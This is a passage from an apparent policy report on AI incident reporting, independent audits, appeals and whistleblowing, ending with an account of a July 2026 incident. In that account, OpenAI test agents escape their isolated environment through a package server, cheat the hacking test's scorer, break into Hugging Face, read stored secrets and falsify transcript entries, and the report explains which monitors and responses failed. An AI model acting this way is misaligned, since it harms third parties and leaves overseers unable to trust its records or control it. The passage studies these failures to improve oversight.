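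The three events suggest that a threshold based on injury will miss most of what people could learn from agents' behaviour. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from the safety organisation Apollo Research, avoids this problem by not requiring any harm. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case" for it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If the case claimed that the model can't reach live government websites, the first visa application would be reportable. However, a developer could avoid reports by making fewer or weaker claims, and a model still in testing might not have a case yet.

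### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions or the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from a particular task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did with its information, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

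An incident usually has causes in more than one group. In the Medicare case, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models (system), couldn't easily find the figures it needed (context), and tried to get around the obstacle instead of reporting failure (cognitive). Each cause suggests a different fix. OpenAI could add safeguards, whoever sets the task could say what to do if the data isn't public, and further training could make the model more willing to give up. The double headphone refund resulted mainly from the gap in the order database, which is a contextual cause.

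A first report should let the recipient identify the system and start testing such explanations. According to Ezell and colleagues, it should include:

- the exact versions of the model and the system, with links to public documentation;
- settings that affect the output, such as how much randomness the model uses;
- the relevant parts of the activity log, with private information removed;
- each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and whether it requires a login.

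The developer or operator should keep the rest for investigators: complete inputs and outputs, records of changes to the system, tool errors, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the same model version to replay the event. Public advisories rarely include this much detail. When researchers found that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal confidential data, the advisories explained the attack but not why Copilot's defences failed to stop it.

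How long companies keep logs matters as much as what the logs contain. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a customer's agent had caused an incident that took 54 days to discover, as the Medicare breach did, those records would already have been deleted.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that people learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements, although several places already had mandatory reporting. It recommends that governments:

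1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage candid, early reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect those who report from some penalties;
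7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second recommendation matters for all three events above, since each involved a model in testing or internal use. But it would achieve little as long as only deaths and injuries had to be reported. Requiring reports of near misses as well might still leave out the visa applications, which never came close to injuring anyone. Legislators would also have to make crossing a boundary reportable in itself, as the US guidance does.

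The seventh is the only one that reaches the last stages, repair and shared lessons. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. California officials said the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 didn't meet their state's reporting threshold.

### Near misses and safe harbours

Near misses are useful because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a type of agent causes an average of one serious incident and 100 near misses a year, and a repair halves both. A year without a serious incident would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because about 37% of years would have none even without it. A fall from 100 near misses to 50 would almost certainly not be luck, but it would be good evidence for the repair only if people still reported as diligently as before and the near misses had the same causes as the serious incidents.

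More reports also mean more work. If 1,000 shops each reported 100 wrong refunds a month, and each report took half an hour to read, the authority would need more than 300 full-time readers. Apollo Research similarly argues that for company security teams, a wide definition of an incident creates unnecessary work, a narrow one misses attacks, and a complicated one delays the response while staff work out whether it applies. The shops would do better to report a monthly total of wrong refunds and file individual reports only for unusual events, such as an agent splitting a payment to avoid a clerk's approval.

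Overlapping rules add to the burden. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a US utility may have to report one cyberattack separately to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) suggests harmonising reporting rules by tying them to public policy purposes. For instance, a warning to potential victims has to be quick, while data for yearly statistics can come later.

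Companies also worry about lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would all help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A safe harbour could stop a regulator from using a prompt report to fine the company, while leaving victims free to sue. It should exclude deliberate violations, or a company could break a rule on purpose and gain protection by reporting it.

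At present, though, developers may face too little legal risk for a safe harbour to change much. US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted on its own. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such break-ins. Developers would have more reason to use a safe harbour if they could be penalised for not reporting, so it probably has to come with a duty to report.

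Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, publishing how the agent entered the Medicare portal before Services Australia had fixed the weakness would have helped attackers. But if reports stay confidential permanently, other operators can't learn from them, and the public can't judge how the authority responded. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but these may cover almost no incidents unless the reporting threshold changes.

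### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total, by the same method that the shop could use to count its agents. Suppose a regulator has reports of 60 incidents, a news database has 40 from the same period, and 12 appear on both. The regulator's list includes 12 of the 40 incidents in the news, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is:

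60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Because the overlap is only 12, the estimate is sensitive to chance. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 200 to 191, with a 95% range of about 117 to 265.

As with the searches for agents, the lists have to be independent, but they often aren't, because conspicuous incidents attract both journalists and regulators. Suppose there are 400 incidents, 100 conspicuous and 300 obscure. The regulator hears of 50 conspicuous and 10 obscure ones, and the news covers 30 conspicuous and 10 obscure ones. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries, but they would share about 15, almost all conspicuous. The formula would give about 160 incidents, or 40% of the true number.

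The estimate can also be too high if too few incidents are matched across the two lists. This happens if companies report to the regulator mainly what the press has missed, or if the regulator removes so many details that nobody can recognise an incident that is also in the news. Combining the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be a poor choice, because both depend on the news and the estimate would probably be too low. A better second list would come from searching agents' logs or network traffic, using the same definition of an incident as the first.

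In 2007, Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared an English hospital's incident reports with the case notes from 1,006 admissions. They found 303 safety incidents in the notes and 54 in the reports, with 33 in both. Multiplying 303 by 54 and dividing by 33 gives an estimated total of about 496 incidents, of which the reporting system caught 11%. It caught harmful incidents in only six of the 110 admissions that had any.

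### What aviation and medicine suggest

The US pilots' reporting system grew out of a safety warning that had not reached other airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

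Protection from punishment can greatly increase the number of incident reports. In 2001, Denmark made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and stopped punishing those who submitted them. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is strong evidence that a safe harbour can get people to report, but it does not show that flights became safer.

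Flying has become much safer over the decades in which incident reporting spread. A joint team of US government and industry experts calculated that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft, collision warnings and crew training also improved in that period, and there was no comparable group of airlines without incident reporting. Reports surely helped to direct some of those improvements, but nobody can say how much of the 83% they account for.

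The evidence from medicine is more direct and less encouraging. A 2015 review of 43 studies of hospital reporting systems, by Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues, found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures because of reports, but little evidence that patients fared better. Another 2015 study, by Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues, found no association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. Reporting could still be useful, since a hospital may report more either because it is more careful or because more goes wrong there.

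One likely reason for the difference is that an aviation regulator can respond to a report by ordering every airline to repair the same part on the same type of aircraft, while each hospital has to change the habits of its own staff. AI agents resemble aircraft in that thousands of operators may use one model, so a developer can repair some faults for all of them at once. Other faults require changes by each operator, as in hospitals. For example, the developer could make the refund agent ask about phone refunds before it pays, but each shop would still have to connect its own phone records to the database.

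## Independent audits and outside reporting channels

Incident reports cover only what a developer or operator notices and decides to disclose. An independent audit, in which people who do not answer to an organisation examine it against stated criteria, can find some of the problems these reports omit. Customers, outside researchers and employees can also reveal problems if they have somewhere to report them and do not face retaliation for doing so.

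### An audit of the refund agent, step by step

Suppose the shop's finance director hires an auditor to examine a quarter in which the agent paid 30,000 refunds.

| Step | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent, all fifty copies of it, and every database it reads |
| Criteria | At most 0.4% of refunds are wrong; a clerk approved every refund above $100 |
| Access | Bank statements, logs, the order database and interviews with clerks |
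| Evidence | A random sample of 1,000 refunds from the bank statements, 10 of them wrong |
| Finding | The agent fails the first criterion; six of the ten errors repeat a refund by phone |
| Publication | A full report for the finance director and the developer, a summary for customers |
| Repair | The IT department connects phone refunds to the order database by an agreed date |
| Re-test | The auditor requests second refunds on 50 test orders that already have a phone refund |

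The scope of an audit limits what the auditor can find. If the audit covered only the agent, the auditor might correctly report that the agent had followed the look-up result every time, and nobody would examine the database.

The shop and the auditor should agree on the criteria before collecting evidence. Otherwise, the shop could choose a limit of 1.5% after seeing the result. Ten errors in 1,000 refunds give an estimated error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The whole interval is above 0.4%, so the failure is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

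If the agent refuses all 50 requests for a second refund in the re-test, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such requests would still succeed. The auditor should also include some requests for refunds that the shop owes, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise pass.

### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
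|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the system fails on the auditor's own tests | Why it fails, and how often it fails in real use |
| Logs and documents | What happened in real cases, and whether staff followed the rules | Anything nobody recorded |
| Model weights and training data | Whether training may have caused a behaviour | How people use the system |
| Staff interviews | Unwritten habits, known problems, other places to look | Whether the accounts are accurate |

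Testing outputs is the easiest to arrange, but it can miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. The organisation may also give the auditor a system that behaves better than the one in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions fully only during laboratory tests, and researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured emissions on the road.

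A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that deeper access can help auditors. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to say how large the advantage is.

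METR, the AI testing organisation, asked for access at all of these levels after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators could also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

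*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level in each audit report would help readers judge how far to trust a clean result.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An organisation that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If five audit firms differ in strictness and every client hires the most lenient, the published results will be too favourable even if every firm is honest. An auditor may also be lenient to keep a client's fees. One whose only clients are six AI developers of similar size would lose about a sixth of its income if one of them left.

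The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

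Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment. A regulator of AI developers could copy the whole package, but judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring emissions.

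### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied audit requirement for AI. Since July 2023, it has required a yearly independent bias audit of software that employers rely on heavily to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

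The audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex. Advocates who asked why the audits left out disability were told it would be too hard to measure, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined which audit reports and notices a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers what the students had missed, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell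 graduates, so results may differ in other parts of the job market.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so two employers with the same software may decide differently. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

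Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without published documents has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, with different legal consequences:

| Explanation | Breach of the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such software | No |
| The employer decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Only if that is wrong |
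| The employer has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses software that the law covers |
| The employer has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| The employer sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| The employer published the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the law requires a conspicuous place |

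Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Some auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8.

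### What the published audits were worth

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because a single low ratio among many puts an audit in that group.

Some audits revealed little about the software in use. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that uses no data from its own applicants.

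Auditors calculated the ratio differently. The law requires them to divide by the highest selection rate, which would keep the ratio at or below 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group.

Missing data caused more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the software in the earlier example also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53, if none of the 50 advanced (a selection rate of 40/150), to 1.2, if all of them did (90/150).

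Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share would fall to 28%.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and examined the published audits of 32 companies that the responsible city department had already reviewed.

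The department had found one problem in the 32 audits. The Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the audits' quality and data, the auditors' independence, and publication. Since all 32 companies had published an audit, this comparison doesn't show how many other companies should have published one.

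Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline failed to pass on 75% of the test calls to the department, and that it told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that conduct these audits most often. The department had received very few complaints, but that is poor evidence of compliance when most test callers couldn't get through.

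The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. This eliminates any bias the software introduced, but the people who now make the decisions may be more or less biased than the software was.

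### New audit duties and the supply of auditors

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do so.

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). They also plan to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for an independent committee of each company's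 board to meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors may therefore start before the companies have settled the standards, which the companies will write themselves. Stan adds that the audits have no completion deadline. A company could meet the December commitment by signing a contract.

Two international standards could help. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Certification assesses an organisation's management, so a certificate is weak evidence that a particular system works well. There is no comparable, widely accepted standard for auditing the safety of the most advanced models, and no general licence for AI auditors.

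Some organisations have relevant experience. Accounting and consulting firms audit large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and 11 firms produced the hiring audits that Gerchick and colleagues found. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five major developers, but testing a model's abilities is only part of auditing a company.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, questions whether private firms should do this work. In its comments on one developer's proposal, it notes that private assessors would have to start from scratch. A government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories to examine, but it would have to compete with those laboratories for experts.

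### Measuring the quality of an audit

The shop can test its auditor by planting faults in a copy of the agent and its records. If the auditor finds 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. Some faults should be visible in the agent's outputs, some only in the logs, and some only to a person who talks to the clerks, so that the shop can see which kinds the auditor misses. The Comptroller's review in New York was a similar test, using real faults. If all 17 potential problems were genuine, the city had found at most 6% of them.

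Another test is to have two auditors examine the same system separately. Suppose they judge 100 controls, agree that 80 pass and 5 fail, and disagree about 15. They agree on 85% of the controls, but because each auditor passes nearly nine in ten, they would agree on about 78% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is only about 0.31 out of 1.

An audit also achieves little if nobody repairs the faults it finds. If the auditor reports 12 faults, the shop says it has repaired 10, and a re-test confirms only 7 of those repairs, the repair rate is 58%, not the 83% given by the shop's own count.

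### Appeals by affected people

An auditor examines a sample, which may not include the customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused. An appeal lets that customer challenge the decision. The customer needs to know that a decision has been made and how to contest it. The person who hears the appeal needs the power to reverse the decision, and also needs evidence beyond what the agent used, because a clerk who looks at the same incomplete order database will probably repeat the agent's mistake.

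In the EU, data protection law already lets people contest a decision that software makes alone and ask for a person to review it, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan may qualify, but a decision about an $80 refund almost certainly doesn't. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, but it will have little effect before December 2027.

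Successful appeals don't necessarily lead to the system being fixed. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to calculate, often wrongly, how much people owed the welfare agency. From 2017, a tribunal ruled in several cases that the method had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the government did not challenge them but kept using the method until November 2019. Somebody therefore has to look for patterns in appeals and have the power to stop the system that causes them.

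The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many of the original decisions were wrong. In 2022, private insurers in the US Medicare programme refused 3.4 million requests for advance approval of treatment, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about 10% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 83% of those at least in part. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and these figures don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

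The shop can estimate this by checking refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the agent refuses 400 refunds a month, 40 customers appeal, and 20 win. The shop then checks a random 100 of the other 360 refusals and finds 10 were wrong, which suggests that about 36 customers a month accept a wrong refusal. Appeals would therefore correct only 20 of about 56 wrong refusals, or 36%.

### Flaw reports by outside researchers

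Outside researchers sometimes find weaknesses in AI systems before anyone is harmed. In 2023, a group found that ChatGPT would reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details, if asked to repeat a word forever. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is common in computer security. It gives the developer time to fix the flaw, and the deadline prevents them from keeping it secret indefinitely.

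Researchers who look for flaws may break a developer's terms of use, lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. At a 2024 National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University said companies needed to be more open or researchers needed safe harbours for testing commercial systems. A safe harbour would have to cover lawsuits and account suspensions. It could require researchers to avoid harming users, collect no more personal data than they need, and tell the developer before publishing.

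Even protected researchers usually see only a system's outputs. They can show that a flaw exists but rarely why, so the developer has to find the cause. A report should also reach other developers, because the same trick may work on their models.

### Whistleblowing

Employees can see what outsiders can't, including dangerous test results that managers have decided not to publish. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

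The protection leaves out most other staff, and its listed recipients for reports do not include outside evaluators such as METR. The law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk also excludes many problems that an employee might reasonably want to report.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for people who work for or with developers of general-purpose models. They can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. The EU's general protections against retaliation have covered such reports since August 2026.

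### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

It can be hard to tell a safety report from a breach of confidentiality, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures but did not identify the information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

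The three disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material for a project with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

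OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. An independent person with access to the messages and the company's rules could investigate without publishing secrets.

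The three researchers also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals. METR considers staff interviews necessary for a thorough investigation, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less in them. Before an investigation starts, a developer could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what staff may share and through which channel.

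## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which is why METR was investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published detailed accounts, which cover most of the mechanisms described so far.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

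OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that they would not mask the models' abilities. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

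Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among these. Agents stuck on such tasks turned the package server into a message board and then reached the internet through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

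About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent obtained the data, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

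| Date (UTC) | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message, asking others for a missing file | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
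| 5 July | After the package server fails, staff open a security incident and find that agents had gained administrator control of the server | 54 |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt server | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | 57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | 65 |
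| 19 July | An alert starts OpenAI's investigation, and staff begin to stop the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 70 |

The alert that started the investigation came 68 days after the first message, 22 days after the June alert and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 27 June, OpenAI still had 14 days to prevent the break-in.

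OpenAI mentions the June alert in the body of its technical report, but not in the report's table of key events or in the timeline of the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents, published on the same day, also differ on how serious the missed warnings were. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

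### Failures to record, notice, pass on and act

OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and it preserved the package server's storage before rebuilding the server in July, so a lack of records was not the main problem.

Detection was a bigger problem. OpenAI has software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it.

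One team saw the message board in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert also found it. But the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance as a warning. Their staff removed a shared credential and blocked the known weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later.

On 27 June, on-call staff failed to act on what they knew. They knew which test was involved and that its agents were communicating through the package server, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Better logs would not have changed this. The staff may have expected a hacking test to trigger hacking alerts, which would help explain their decision.

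The response on 19 July was also slow. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If staff had been paged at 12:03 under this rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule would have made no difference on 27 June if staff had given that alert a lower severity rating.

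### How far investigators could trust the records

Hugging Face also had good records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

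Hugging Face could not tell from the records which model the agents used or which company ran them. The two companies made the connection on 20 July because both had found the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Many agents at OpenAI had shared one login for the package server, so the login alone could not show which agent had written a message.

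Wijk and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.

More seriously, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified to show something other than what happened. For instance, one command appeared to print a different word from the one it should have printed. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search missed several other cases they knew about. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the test's automated scorer,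 not human investigators.

A separate record from the machine that executed the commands might have exposed these false entries, if the agents could not reach it. A tamper-evident log would not have, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or only attempts to change earlier entries, which Wijk and colleagues never saw succeed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen its report before both reports were published.

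### Who was notified, and when

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package server's software, about a weakness that the agents had used. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, having already reported it to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it told Hugging Face that its own agents might have been responsible.

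OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role in a post on 21 July. In an update a week later, it said agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI also informed EU officials. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI did so before the incident became public.

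OpenAI informed Hugging Face about a day after the alert on 19 July, so a 72-hour deadline that started with that alert would not have sped up the notice. A duty to report the events of 5 July, when agents took control of an internal server without being instructed to, might have helped more. Those events would probably count as a control incident under the US guidance published in October. A report within 72 hours would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in. It could have prevented the attack only if the recipient had quickly questioned OpenAI's decision to resume the tests.

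Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after the announcement.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

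### Whether the law required a report

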